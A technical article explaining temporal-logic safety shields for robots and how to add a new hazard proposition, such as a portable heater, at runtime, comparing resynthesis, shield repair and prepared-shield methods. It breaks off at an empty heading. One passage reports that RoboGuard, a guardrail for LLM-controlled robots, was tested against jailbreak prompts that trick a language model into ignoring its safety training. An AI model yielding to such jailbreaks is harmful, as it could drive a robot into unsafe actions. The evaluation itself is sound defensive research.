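# Adding new propositions to a robot's temporal-logic safety shield while it is running

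## What a shield can express, and what a new kind of object changes

A shield is a program that sits between a robot's planner and its motors and blocks any action that could lead the robot to break a safety rule. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events may unfold over time. A synthesis program then builds the shield from the rules and a model of the robot's surroundings. If the model is correct, the robot is proven to follow the rules whatever actions the planner chooses. But the rules can refer only to things for which the engineers defined symbols. When a robot in someone's home meets a kind of object that has no symbol, somebody has to add one while the robot is running.

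The idea of a shield came from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small safety component to circuits too complex to verify in full. One of its examples is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The shield enforces three properties: the lights are never green on both roads, both are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The designers still decide how the controller times its phases. The synthesis program produced this shield in a fraction of a second.

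Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shielding to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and will therefore try dangerous actions unless something stops it. Their shield can act before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, replacing any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one.

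### A house with five places and one rule

Suppose a wheeled robot moves among five places in a house: the hall, the doorway, the ramp, the kitchen floor and the stair head. It can stay in the hall, on the kitchen floor or at the stair head. From the hall it can go to the doorway, and from the doorway either back to the hall or on to the ramp. It cannot stop on the ramp and must steer to either the kitchen floor or the stair head. From the kitchen floor it can return to the hall. It cannot leave the stair head.

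An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at each moment and contains no smaller statements, such as "the robot is at the stairs", written *stairs*. The vocabulary is the finite set of atomic propositions that a specification may mention. In this house, it consists of *hall*, *doorway*, *ramp*, *kitchen* and *stairs*. The labelling function assigns to each state the subset of the vocabulary that is true there, so the kitchen floor gets the set {*kitchen*}. Five propositions allow 32 subsets, of which the house uses five.

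On a real robot, the labelling function relies partly on a map and partly on perception. Propositions can describe things other than the robot's position, such as whether a cup is on a table (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*). As the robot moves, the labelling function produces a sequence of sets, such as {*hall*}, {*doorway*}, {*ramp*}, {*kitchen*}.

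Linear temporal logic describes which of these sequences are acceptable. It joins propositions with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and adds operators for time:

- "Always p" holds if p is true at the present step and at every later one.
- "Next p" holds if p is true one step from now.
- "p until q" holds if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The robot's one rule is "always not *stairs*". If the robot starts in the hall on this map, the rule "always, if *ramp*, then next *kitchen*" would rule out the same behaviour, because the ramp is the only way to the stair head. The rule "not *ramp* until *doorway*" would require the robot to reach the doorway at some point and to keep off the ramp before then.

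This type of shield enforces a safety specification, meaning rules whose violation can always be seen after finitely many steps. "Always not *stairs*" qualifies because once the robot reaches the stair head, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Not *ramp* until *doorway*" does not qualify because a robot that parks in the hall forever violates it, but an observer could never confirm this after finitely many steps. The robot might still set off for the doorway.

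### From the rule to the shield

The first input to synthesis is a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the set of true propositions at each step and enters a rejecting state when a rule is broken. The rule "always not *stairs*" needs only two states. The machine stays in its initial state until it reads a set containing *stairs*, then moves permanently to the rejecting state. Other rules need more memory. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank whose inlet valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton must track how long ago the valve last switched.

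The second ingredient is an abstraction, a finite model of the robot and its surroundings that must include every move the real system can make. The five places and the moves between them are an abstraction of the house that leaves out the robot's exact position, its speed and the furniture. An abstraction may also include moves that never happen in reality, but these make the shield more cautious. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the surroundings ever do something that the abstraction rules out, the guarantee no longer holds from that point on.

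Both ingredients take human work, which in current practice comes before deployment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a software library in which the user supplies the model and writes a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the model. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training begins, and at run time the shield only applies the stored results. Its shields are probabilistic, unlike the house robot's, which is of the older yes-or-no kind. One configuration in the paper uses a risk threshold of 5% for reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.

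The synthesis program uses the automaton and the abstraction to build a safety game between the robot and its environment. The environment determines what the robot observes, the robot picks an action, and the robot loses if the automaton ever enters its rejecting state. The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can obey the specification forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with every state in which the specification is still unbroken. It then repeatedly removes states from which no action guarantees that the robot stays in the set, until there are none left to remove.

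In the house, each move has a single outcome and the environment makes no choices, so the calculation is short. The stair head is excluded from the start. The hall and the kitchen floor are in the winning region because the robot can stay there, the doorway because the robot can turn back to the hall, and the ramp because the robot can steer to the kitchen floor.

The shield permits only actions that keep the robot in the winning region. The only move in the house that leaves this region is from the ramp to the stair head, so the shield blocks only that move. The shield is also nonblocking, meaning it always leaves at least one permitted action. This is because the program would have removed any state without one. On the ramp, the only permitted action is to roll on to the kitchen floor.

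Here the shield can wait until the last moment because the ramp has a safe exit, but often a shield has to act sooner. A car heading for a cliff must brake well before the edge, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out. In their water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres and the shield refuses to open the valve above 93, because once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, with up to two litres flowing in each second and possibly none flowing out. The shield in the house would also have to act sooner if the ramp were slippery and chance decided on which side the robot came out. The robot would then have no sure way of avoiding the stairs once on the ramp, so the ramp would no longer be in the winning region and the shield would have to turn the robot back at the doorway.

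### A heater on the kitchen floor

Someone now puts a portable heater on the kitchen floor. It is hot, the robot has plastic bumpers, and the robot's perception system has no object class that fits it. The labelling function still returns {*kitchen*} for the kitchen floor. Since that label doesn't include *stairs*, the automaton stays in the same state.

On the ramp, the robot cannot stop and the old shield blocks the stair head, so the only action the shield permits takes the robot to the heater. The shield has not malfunctioned, since "always not *stairs*" still holds and so does its proof. Simply adding a rule about heaters to the automaton would not work, because the automaton reads only the 32 subsets of the old vocabulary, and {*kitchen*, *heater*} is not one of them.

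The rule "always not *kitchen*" needs no new symbol, and it keeps the robot away from the heater as long as the heater stays in the kitchen. But it would also keep the robot out of the kitchen after someone had removed the heater, and it would not keep the robot away from the heater if someone carried it into the hall. Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas show the same difference in a patrol task in *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces*. The task can tell the robot to avoid any region that an obstacle occupies, which takes four propositions in all, or it can list the occupied regions by name, which takes ten. The two versions are equivalent only if the list is correct. If another obstacle appears, the list has to be extended, while the version with a general *obstacle* proposition stays the same.

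### Four changes that look alike

A heater is one of several surprises that can look much the same through the robot's cameras but differ in how much an engineer has to edit.

| Change | Example in the house | What the engineer edits |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of a known kind | A flight of steps down to the garden turns up at the edge of the kitchen floor | The label of one place |
| A newly found region | A door off the kitchen opens on to a pantry | The abstraction, and any rule that lists regions |
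| A new kind that an old symbol covers | An open floor hatch, a drop like the stairs | The detector behind *stairs* |
| A new kind that needs a new symbol | The portable heater | The vocabulary, the labelling function and the rules |

Any of the four cases may change the winning region and so require recomputing the shield (resynthesis). Only the heater requires someone to state a hazard that the specification could not express before.

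Work on robots in partly known places deals mostly with the easier cases. In *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2026), the robot starts with the complete set of labels it may meet and explores to find out which place carries which, so the vocabulary never grows. Guo and colleagues let the robot receive updates at run time about which moves are possible and which labels a region has, but they keep the formula fixed. By their test, the robot's current plan remains valid after an update exactly when it uses none of the deleted transitions. A shield cannot rely on this test because it must be right for every path the planner might choose, not just one planned route.

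Handling newly found regions comes closer to a true vocabulary extension. *Guaranteeing High-Level Behaviors while Exploring Partially Known Maps* (Sarid, Xu and Kress-Gazit, 2012) presents a method that adjusts the abstraction when the robot's sensors detect a region, rewrites the specification automatically and resynthesises the controller. The method preserves the robot's state and its record of completed tasks across the change, and the researchers demonstrated it on a wheeled robot in their laboratory. If the specification refers to regions by name, the pantry adds a proposition, which is technically a vocabulary extension. It is a mild one because the robot's localisation can already distinguish rooms, and nobody has to specify how a pantry might affect the robot.

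Deciding whether a new object needs a new symbol takes judgement. An engineer could label the heater *stairs*, and the existing rule would keep the robot off it, but everything else that refers to stairs would then apply to the heater too. A heater can be cold or removed, and anyone who relaxed the rule for a cold heater would relax it for the staircase as well. The floor hatch can share the label because the robot should treat it exactly as it treats the stairs. An old symbol is enough if the existing rules already produce the right behaviour towards the new object in every situation that matters, which they don't for the heater.

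### The steps of a vocabulary extension

A vocabulary extension adds one or more atomic propositions to the vocabulary while the robot is operating. For the heater it runs as follows.

1. Flag the object. The perception system reports something that fits none of its classes. Recognising novelty reliably is a research problem in its own right; assume that it has worked.

2. Get a hazard label, a statement of what is dangerous about the object. It may come from a person in the house or from a language model. "That gets hot, keep away from it" would do.

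3. Build a detector for the new proposition, so that the labelling function returns *heater* in the right states. Somebody must first decide what the word is to mean: that the robot is on the same stretch of floor as the heater, say, or within half a metre of it, or within half a metre while it is switched on. With the five-place abstraction only the coarsest reading is available, since the model has no distances in it. If the detector is missing, the rule is worthless in a way that is easy to overlook. *Heater* is then never true, and the robot obeys "always not *heater*" while leaning against the heater.

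4. Write the hazard rule, the temporal-logic formula into which the hazard label is turned. Here it is "always not *heater*", which joins the old rule with an "and".

5. Compute the shield from the longer specification and the relabelled abstraction. The new shield has to stop the robot at the doorway, because both exits from the ramp are now bad. The computation can also end with the finding that the specification is unrealizable, meaning that no controller can guarantee it from the state the robot is in.

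6. Hand over. The handover is the moment at which the new shield replaces the one in force, and the robot may be anywhere in the house when it comes. The new automaton also has to start in a state that fits what has already happened. For two "always not" rules that is trivial. For a rule like the one on the water valve, the new automaton has to take over the count of seconds from the old one.

The old shield stays in force until the handover. A robot waiting in the hall is no worse off, but one that enters the ramp before then will end up at the heater.

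## Rewriting the specification and computing the shield again

The most direct way to deal with the heater is to add the proposition *heater*, join "always not *heater*" to the old rule, and rerun the synthesis program that the engineers used before deployment. If the program finds a shield, that shield has the same kind of proof as the old one, and the proof now covers the heater. Nobody needs to have thought of heaters in advance, whereas an engineer who computes shields beforehand and combines them later can cover only the hazards they anticipated.

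### The calculation with the heater in it

The old automaton reads subsets of five propositions, but the labelling function now returns one of the 64 subsets of six. The engineer can keep the old automaton by making it ignore the new proposition, *heater*, so that it treats {*kitchen*, *heater*} exactly as it treated {*kitchen*}. A second automaton, also with two states, reads only *heater* and moves to its rejecting state when that proposition is in the set. The two run side by side, and the combined machine rejects as soon as either does. *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Gundana and Kress-Gazit, 2023) joins automata in this way when a user adds a requirement to a robot's task. The joint automaton uses the union of the two vocabularies, and each half reads only its own part.

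The kitchen floor's label on the map changes to {*kitchen*, *heater*}, while the other labels and the moves between places stay the same. The synthesis program removes places round by round, as it did for the old shield. The starting set, W₀, contains the places where the robot breaks no rule, and W₁, W₂ and so on are the sets left after each round.

- W₀ is {hall, doorway, ramp}. The stair head breaks the old rule and the kitchen floor breaks the new one.
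- W₁ is {hall, doorway}. The ramp drops out because the robot cannot stop there and both exits lead to places outside W₀. The hall stays because the robot can remain in it, and the doorway because the robot can turn back to the hall.
- W₂ is the same as W₁, so the calculation ends.

Before the heater came, the winning region had four places and the shield blocked one move, from the ramp to the stair head. Now the region has two places. In the hall the robot may stay or go to the doorway, and from the doorway it may only go back to the hall.

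The program derived the rule about the ramp by working backwards from the two hazards. The need to derive such rules is the main reason to solve the game again instead of patching the old shield. A patch that only blocked entry to the kitchen would let the robot roll on to the ramp and then forbid both exits. Since the robot cannot stop on the ramp, it would have to break one rule or the other.

The new symbol is useful when the heater moves. If someone carries the heater into the hall, the rule and the automaton stay the same, and only the labels of two places change. W₀ is now {doorway, ramp, kitchen floor}. The first round removes nothing, because the doorway leads to the ramp, the ramp leads to the kitchen floor, and the robot can stay on the kitchen floor. The new shield keeps the robot out of the hall, whereas the stopgap rule "always not *kitchen*" would have confined it to the two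 places nearest the heater.

With one heater in the hall and another in the kitchen, W₀ is {doorway, ramp}. The ramp drops out in the first round and the doorway in the second, leaving the set empty. The specification is therefore unrealizable from every place in the house, so someone has to move a heater or give up a rule.

### When the rule needs more than a new label

The heater example is easy partly because the five-place map already contains everything the new rule needs. Suppose instead that the person says the heater is dangerous only while it is switched on. The abstraction then needs ten states, one for each of the five places with the heater on or off. In the workflow that Pranger and Könighofer describe, synthesis starts by reducing the full model to the features that matter for the current specification. A feature that only the new rule uses is therefore likely to be missing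 from the old abstraction, and the engineer has to get it from the fuller model, if one exists.

In a safety game, the environment controls the heater's switch and may turn it on at any step. A robot that leaves the ramp for the kitchen could find the heater hot on arrival, so the ramp drops out of the winning region as before. The more precise rule helps only a robot that is already in the kitchen beside a cold heater, since it can still leave for the hall. To let the robot enter the kitchen, someone has to add an assumption, such as that nobody switches the heater on from when the robot leaves the doorway until it returns to the hall. The guarantee then depends on that assumption as well as on the labels and the map.

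### How Sarid, Xu and Kress-Gazit handled a new region

The closest precedent for the whole cycle is Sarid and colleagues' 2012 work on robots that explore partly known maps. They built it into LTLMoP, a toolkit for turning temporal-logic specifications into robot controllers, and demonstrated it on a Pioneer 3-DX, a small wheeled research robot. They synthesise a hybrid controller, which combines discrete decisions about where to go next with continuous control of the robot's motion. This controller chooses all of the robot's behaviour, whereas a shield only filters the choices of a separate planner.

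To include the pantry off the kitchen, the abstraction would need a sixth place and the moves between it and the kitchen floor. The rewritten specification would have to include the pantry in tasks such as "visit every room" and mention the new door in any rules about possible moves. The robot would then continue from where it is, under a controller computed for the new formula and map.

Carrying on depends on the record of completed tasks that the method preserves. *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (2023) gives an example of what goes wrong without that record. A robot has to bring a box to the office before it picks up another one. When it cannot find the drop zone, it replans from scratch without its execution history, and the new plan begins with picking up a box, which the task forbids. A new shield whose rules depend on past events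 can make the same mistake when it replaces the old one.

According to *Temporal logic motion planning in unknown environments*, the method handles only specifications in GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1). A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the robot keeps to these guarantees". Each side can contain starting conditions, rules that link one step to the next, and goals that must come true again and again. Researchers accept the restriction because synthesis in this fragment takes much less computation than in the full logic. "Always not *heater*" is a rule that each step must obey, so it fits within GR(1), and the restriction does not prevent a vocabulary extension of this sort.

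A program can automatically rewrite the formula for a new region, such as a pantry, because every region enters the formula in the same way, as a place with neighbours. A new kind of object, such as a heater, has no standard role. The program would need information on whether the robot should avoid the heater, approach it slowly, keep other things away from it or ignore it, which a sensor reading of its shape doesn't provide. Sarid and colleagues show how to get from a changed formula to a new controller on a moving robot. They don't address the earlier step, in which somebody decides what the new symbol means and builds a detector for it.

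### Changing the map, the task or the assumptions

Most later work in this line keeps the set of propositions fixed and changes something else. Guo and colleagues update the moves and labels on the map. Their method cannot add new propositions, because a corrected label can contain only propositions that the formula already uses. For example, a label could not be corrected to {*kitchen*, *heater*} if the formula did not use *heater*.

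They tested the method in simulation on a patrol robot in a grid of 36 cells, starting with a map that showed no obstacles. In the first cell the robot learned of two walls and six occupied cells. This removed 324 transitions from the product automaton, the 144-state graph that combines the map with the automaton for the task. For each broken step in its plan, the program looked for a detour that rejoined the rest of the plan, without searching the whole graph again. It would search for a different ending only if no detour existed. The program needed ten calls to the search routine after the first update and thirteen after the second.

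Even with an *obstacle* symbol that covered heaters, two of their assumptions could fail. They assume that the workspace is static, so that each part of a region's label changes at most once, and that the robot learns of the change before it first enters the region. A portable heater violates the first assumption when someone carries it out of the room again. A heater that appears in a room the robot has already visited violates the second.

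With a heater on the kitchen floor, the robot can no longer run any errand in the kitchen, so it needs a way to handle the rest of its task. In *Iterative Temporal Planning in Uncertain Environments with Partial Satisfaction Guarantees*, Lahijanian, Maly and colleagues (2016) split the specification into a hard safety constraint, which the robot must never violate, and a soft task, which it may complete only in part. In their example, a cleaning robot in an office with a lobby and five rooms has to water plants, switch off a coffee machine, clean a blackboard and fetch a duster before dusting a desk. It must always avoid a demonstration area in the lobby, and it must never enter the blackboard room straight after watering the plants. If closed doors cut off the plants and the duster, the robot does the tasks it still can and obeys both safety rules.

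The best way to partly satisfy a task depends on what the user intended but did not write down, such as whether the order of the errands matters. The paper therefore gives three methods of partial satisfaction for three types of unstated ordering. The planner also repairs only the parts of the abstraction affected by a new obstacle, whereas an earlier version rebuilt all of it.

When the robot's sensors report an unknown obstacle, Lahijanian and colleagues' planner redraws the map around it, also without adding a symbol. This would not be enough for the heater, because an obstacle here means something the robot cannot drive through. The robot would steer around the casing but could still park right beside it. Their division into hard and soft constraints is useful here, since errands in the kitchen should have lower priority than "always not *heater*" after an extension. It does not help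 in the house with two heaters, where the safety rules alone are impossible to satisfy.

Other researchers change what the robot assumes about its surroundings. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, point out that users often do not know which assumptions to write, and that the assumptions they do write can fail during execution. Their controllers contain recovery transitions, which let the robot continue towards its goals after an assumption fails, when possible. A second process works out assumptions from the robot's observations, starting with a set of candidates and updating it whenever an event contradicts it. The method changes the formulas about the environment but has no step that introduces a symbol for a new kind of object.

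*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (2024) adds skills instead. In one example, a robot is about to drive through an aisle on the assumption that obstacles stay put when an obstacle moves into the aisle. The repair gives the robot a new skill that takes it along a walkway, but the specification could refer to obstacles from the start.

### Repairing a shield when its assumptions fail

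Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, recompute a shield during operation. A checker watches for events that break one of the shield's assumptions. When it finds one, the system pauses the learning agent and starts a repair program based on inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, in this case the sequence of events that broke the assumption. The program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. If the specification has become unrealizable, the synthesiser returns a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation, and the program uses it to weaken the guarantees as well. Then the synthesiser computes a new shield.

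One of the two test cases is a controller for a mine pump. The pump has to run after the water rises, and it has to be off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both guarantees. The repair changes the first guarantee so that the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane.

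Across ten training runs, agents with the adaptive shield had a success rate of 1.00 when tested in conditions that broke the assumption, against 0.00 for agents whose fixed shield enforced both original guarantees. The second test case is *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine has to pick up divers before its oxygen runs out. The researchers made the oxygen fall twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped only those diver-reaching goals that had become impossible. The success rates were again 1.00 for the adaptive shield and 0.00 for the fixed shield computed from the original specification. These rates measure compliance with the repaired guarantees, which may not be the ones an engineer would have chosen. The repaired shield for the mine, for example, allows flooding while methane persists.

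The method would not help with the heater, for two reasons. First, the checker compares the old propositions with the old assumptions. When the robot rolls up to the heater, the labelling function returns {*kitchen*}, which breaks no assumption, so the repair never starts. Second, Georgescu and colleagues prove that every behaviour that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the repaired ones, so a repair can only weaken the guarantees. A hazard rule strengthens them, because it forbids behaviour that was previously acceptable, such as waiting on the kitchen floor.

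After a repair by this method, the current state is certain to lie in the new winning region, so the agent can carry on without getting stuck. The proof relies on the guarantees becoming weaker, so it does not apply when a new rule strengthens them. For example, a robot that is on the ramp when the heater rule takes effect is already outside the new region.

### User edits during execution

Gundana and Kress-Gazit come closest to formally extending the vocabulary, because the requirement a user adds may use statements that the old specification lacked. They work in an event-based form of signal temporal logic, which replaces many of the true-or-false propositions with inequalities over measured quantities and attaches time limits to the temporal operators. It can express rules such as "stay at least half a metre from the heater for the next ten minutes". During execution, the user can join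 a new requirement to the current one with "and" or "or", exchange one inequality for another, or change a time limit. In one example, the user adds a third room while the robot is patrolling two. They demonstrated the framework on a Hello Robot Stretch.

A user could add the heater rule in this way, and the construction with the union of two vocabularies would handle the new symbol. But the framework assumes that the robot knows the positions of all static obstacles in advance and of all moving ones during execution. The inequality for the heater depends on the heater's position, so the robot must already be able to detect the heater.

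The framework also offers less than a shield does, because it does not solve a game against the environment. At each step it picks the route through the automaton whose next transition the robot can currently satisfy by the widest margin. It turns that choice into motion with control barrier functions, a control-theory technique for keeping a system inside a safe set. If the robot's limited speed will make it miss a requirement, the framework warns the user and suggests a different edit. In the house, a robot using this framework might enter the ramp because it satisfied every inequality by a wide margin at that moment, and warn the user when it was too late to turn back.

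### What exists on physical robots

No published system appears to carry out the whole process on a physical robot, from first seeing a new kind of object to recomputing the shield. Several systems carry out much of it, and those that use language models handle the part that Sarid and colleagues left out.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks plans that a language model has written for a robot. The robot's map is a graph whose nodes are regions and objects and whose edges are the paths between them. RoboGuard builds its propositions from this graph and the list of actions the robot can perform. If the graph contains *region 1* and *region 2* and the robot can drive, the propositions are "go to region 1" and "go to region 2". The vocabulary therefore grows automatically with the map. A second language model,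 which receives no input from the user, reads the map and a list of general rules such as "do not harm humans" and writes temporal-logic rules for the current situation.

The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot. They used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. With RoboGuard, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%. This is good evidence that a language model can write usable rules about a changing map, although the tests involved malicious instructions, not unfamiliar objects.

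RoboGuard translates the proposed plan into a sequence of propositions and runs that sequence through an automaton for the safety rules, but it does not compute a winning region. If the automaton accepts the sequence, the robot follows the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard falls back on the safety specification. Suppose the language model has correctly written "never go to the kitchen" because of the heater. A plan whose only step is "go to the ramp" obeys that rule, so RoboGuard would approve it, and the robot would roll off the ramp into the kitchen or down the stairs.

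*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with the same gap. A person states a safety rule in English, a language model translates it into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formula. An automaton then follows the robot's actions and blocks any that would break the rule. When it blocks one, the language model that plans for the robot receives an explanation and tries again. The paper reports tests on 20 simulated household tasks with five constraints each, and on a real robot. The translation must map every expression to a predefined vocabulary, so the user can add rules but not symbols. The monitor accepts an unfinished sequence of actions if the automaton can still reach an accepting state. This test ignores the layout of the house, so on the ramp the automaton for "always not *heater*" can still accept even though the floor plan has made a violation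 certain.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) includes a step for handling unforeseen hazards. The system's developers based its library of hazard templates on ISO 13482, a safety standard for robots in the home. When a command involves a hazard outside the library, the system marks the hazard as unbound and asks the user to create a new template, which can contain conditions that must always hold and rules for aborting a task. This corresponds to getting a hazard label and turning it into a rule. The system uses the result to decide whether to accept the command, but does not synthesize a shield.

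*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) covers shields for systems that change after deployment. But its shields consist of inequalities on the physical state, for example that the distance to a construction site must exceed the braking distance, so they have no set of propositions to extend.

| Work | New symbols | New rules | Solves a game against the environment | Physical robot |
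|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarid and colleagues | For new regions | The program rewrites the formula to fit the new map | Yes | Pioneer 3-DX |
| Gundana and Kress-Gazit | With the user's formula | The user adds or edits them | No | Hello Robot Stretch |
| Georgescu and colleagues | None | The program weakens old ones | Yes | None |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | From the robot's current map | A language model writes them | No | Clearpath Jackal |
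| Yang and colleagues | None | A person states them and an expert checks the formula | No | Yes |

An obvious next step would be to combine RoboGuard's growing vocabulary with the resynthesis of Sarid and colleagues, but RoboGuard's map would not be a sufficient abstraction for computing the new shield. Its edges show only which regions the robot can travel between. An edge from the ramp to the kitchen floor does not record that a robot on the ramp cannot stop. A safety game on that graph would treat waiting on the ramp as safe, and the resulting shield would let the robot leave the doorway.

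## Preparing for new hazards before deployment

A robot keeps moving under its old shield while a new one is computed, so some researchers conclude that it should not compute shields from scratch while it is running. They think engineers should decide before deployment which safety rules could come up and do the slow calculations then, so that the robot only has to pick out the rules that apply. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) make this case for robots that discover obstacles as they go in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, and warn that the delay from recomputing a shield could be fatal.

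Any subset of n possible rules might be in force at once, so preparing for every case means covering 2^n specifications. Ten rules give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. Corsi and colleagues instead compute only n shields in advance and combine them on the robot.

### One shield for each forbidden place

The method starts with a finite list of atomic safe sets, which engineers fix before deployment. An atomic safe set is a set of states that the robot must never leave, such as "everywhere in the house except the kitchen floor". At any moment, the specification in force is a conjunction of some of these sets, so the robot must stay inside all the selected ones.

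The house needs five atomic safe sets, each leaving out one place. Their 32 combinations cover every arrangement of hazards, as long as each hazard takes up a whole place. With the heater on the kitchen floor, the runtime selects "keep off the kitchen floor" and "keep off the stair head". If someone carries the heater into the hall, the runtime replaces "keep off the kitchen floor" with "keep off the hall".

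This scheme doesn't use the word *heater*, so the vocabulary never has to grow. Somebody must still tell the robot that the object is dangerous, and the robot must track its location. It uses this information to select rules, whereas with a vocabulary extension the robot would use it to determine when a new proposition is true.

Before deployment, the synthesis program computes one shield for each atomic safe set, which makes five for the house. Each shield must be maximally permissive, meaning it blocks an action only if that action could take the robot out of the winning region. If some shield can enforce a safety specification, there is exactly one maximally permissive set of allowed actions for it. Goals that the robot must eventually reach do not have a unique set like this, so the method covers only safety rules.

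On the robot, the first step is to intersect the selected shields. The intersection permits an action only if every selected shield permits it.

### The dead end on the ramp

Intersection alone fails on the ramp. The table shows the actions the old shield permits, those a shield for "always not *heater*" alone would permit with the heater on the kitchen floor, and those both permit.

| Robot's place | Shield against the stairs | Shield against the heater | Both |
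|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Stay, go to doorway | Stay, go to doorway | Stay, go to doorway |
| Doorway | Go to hall or ramp | Go to hall or ramp | Go to hall or ramp |
| Ramp | Go to kitchen floor | Go to stair head | Nothing |

Each shield is correct for its own rule. The old shield lets the robot onto the ramp because the kitchen floor is a safe exit, and the heater shield lets it on because the stair head is a safe exit under the heater rule. The intersection of the two shields therefore lets the robot onto the ramp and then forbids every move. Corsi and colleagues give a seven-state example of the same problem, in which each of two rules closes one of the two exits from a state.

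The second step removes such dead ends. The program sends every action outside the intersection to an artificial losing state, then solves a safety game on what remains. The ramp has no action left, so the program removes it and blocks the move onto it from the doorway. The resulting shield is the same as one computed from scratch.

Corsi and colleagues prove that the two results always agree on a given model. A shield that satisfies both rules also satisfies each rule separately, so both maximally permissive shields permit everything it permits. Searching inside their intersection therefore cannot miss a solution.

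The search is faster than calculating from scratch because each round takes less time when fewer transitions are left in the model. The prepared shields have already removed the transitions that are unsafe under a single rule, so the program only has to find states from which the robot can obey each rule alone but not all of them together. In a house with five places, the time saved is negligible because both methods remove the ramp in the first round.

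### An experiment with 400 squares

Corsi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a Dubins vehicle, a standard model of a vehicle that moves in the direction it faces and steers by turning. Its state is its two position coordinates and its heading. At each step a learned controller chooses a speed and a turning rate, and small disturbances push the vehicle off course. The shield receives information only about a square extending one unit from the vehicle in each direction, while the learned controller has the whole map.

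The researchers built the abstraction by dividing positions, headings and actions into a grid. On the coarsest grid, the visible area has 20 by 20 squares, and an obstacle might occupy any of them, so there are 400 atomic safe sets and 2^400 possible specifications. The squares move with the vehicle, so engineers can reuse the prepared shields in any surroundings.

| Side of a square | Heading interval (radians) | Time for the abstraction | Time for the prepared shields |
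|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

These times, measured on a personal computer, are short enough for engineers to redo the preparation whenever they change the robot. In tests on 70 randomly generated navigation problems per grid, using the prepared shields was almost always faster than recomputing the shield from scratch at every step. The gap widened as the grid became finer, up to a factor of five.

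Even so, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, while a step in the model lasts 0.1 seconds. The simulation can wait for the calculation to finish, but in three seconds a physical vehicle moving at the top speed of 0.4 units per second would travel 1.2 units, which is further than it can see. The experiment supports preparing shields over recomputing them, but it does not show that prepared shields can keep up with a moving robot on this hardware.

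### Handing over while obstacles come into view

A slow calculation can endanger the robot if nothing adequate protects it in the meantime. At every step the vehicle sees a slightly different square, so it needs a different shield. It may already be outside the new shield's winning region, and Corsi and colleagues propose a handover algorithm for this case.

The algorithm treats everything the vehicle cannot see as unsafe. The researchers put an artificial fence, 0.3 units thick, around the visible square and excluded it from every atomic safe set. A shield computed for one view therefore keeps the vehicle inside that view forever, however far it is from its destination. At each step the algorithm does the following:

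1. It computes the shield for the current view.
2. If the vehicle's state is in the new winning region, the new shield takes over.
3. Otherwise, the old shield stays in force, and the algorithm keeps track of where the vehicle is within the old view.

Suppose a vehicle needs the whole visible square to be free to turn round. It moves one step to the right, and an obstacle appears at the edge of the new view. The new winning region is empty, so the old shield stays in force and guides the vehicle through its turn. Later the vehicle reaches a position from which a shield can be built for the new surroundings, and that shield takes over.

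Corsi and colleagues prove that a vehicle always has a safe action if it starts where a shield exists. The old shield is nonblocking, so it always allows an action, and that action is still safe because nothing in the old view has moved. The proof assumes that all obstacles are stationary, including those the vehicle has not seen yet. Under that assumption, a delay in calculating the new shield should slow the vehicle's progress but not make it unsafe, since the old shield can stay in force a little longer.

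The simulated vehicle also sometimes got stuck, which Corsi and colleagues describe as a known difficulty with shields. They leave this problem and moving obstacles to future work.

The assumption of stationary obstacles is hard to maintain in a house, where someone may pick up the heater and carry it towards the robot. Adding a hazard label can also undermine the safety argument when nothing moves. Suppose the heater has been in the robot's view from the start, but the runtime has treated the kitchen floor as free because nobody had labelled the heater. When the label arrives, the robot is already on the ramp, which is outside the new winning region. The algorithm therefore keeps the old shield, which sends the robot into the heater. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the old shield avoided every hazard in view.

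The runtime could close this gap by treating every unclassified object as an obstacle until someone labels it harmless. A robot that could see the heater from the doorway would then turn back before anyone spoke. Labels would mostly remove restrictions instead of adding them, which suits the handover algorithm because a robot that is safe under the stricter rules is also safe under the looser ones.

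### Rules about temperature and distance

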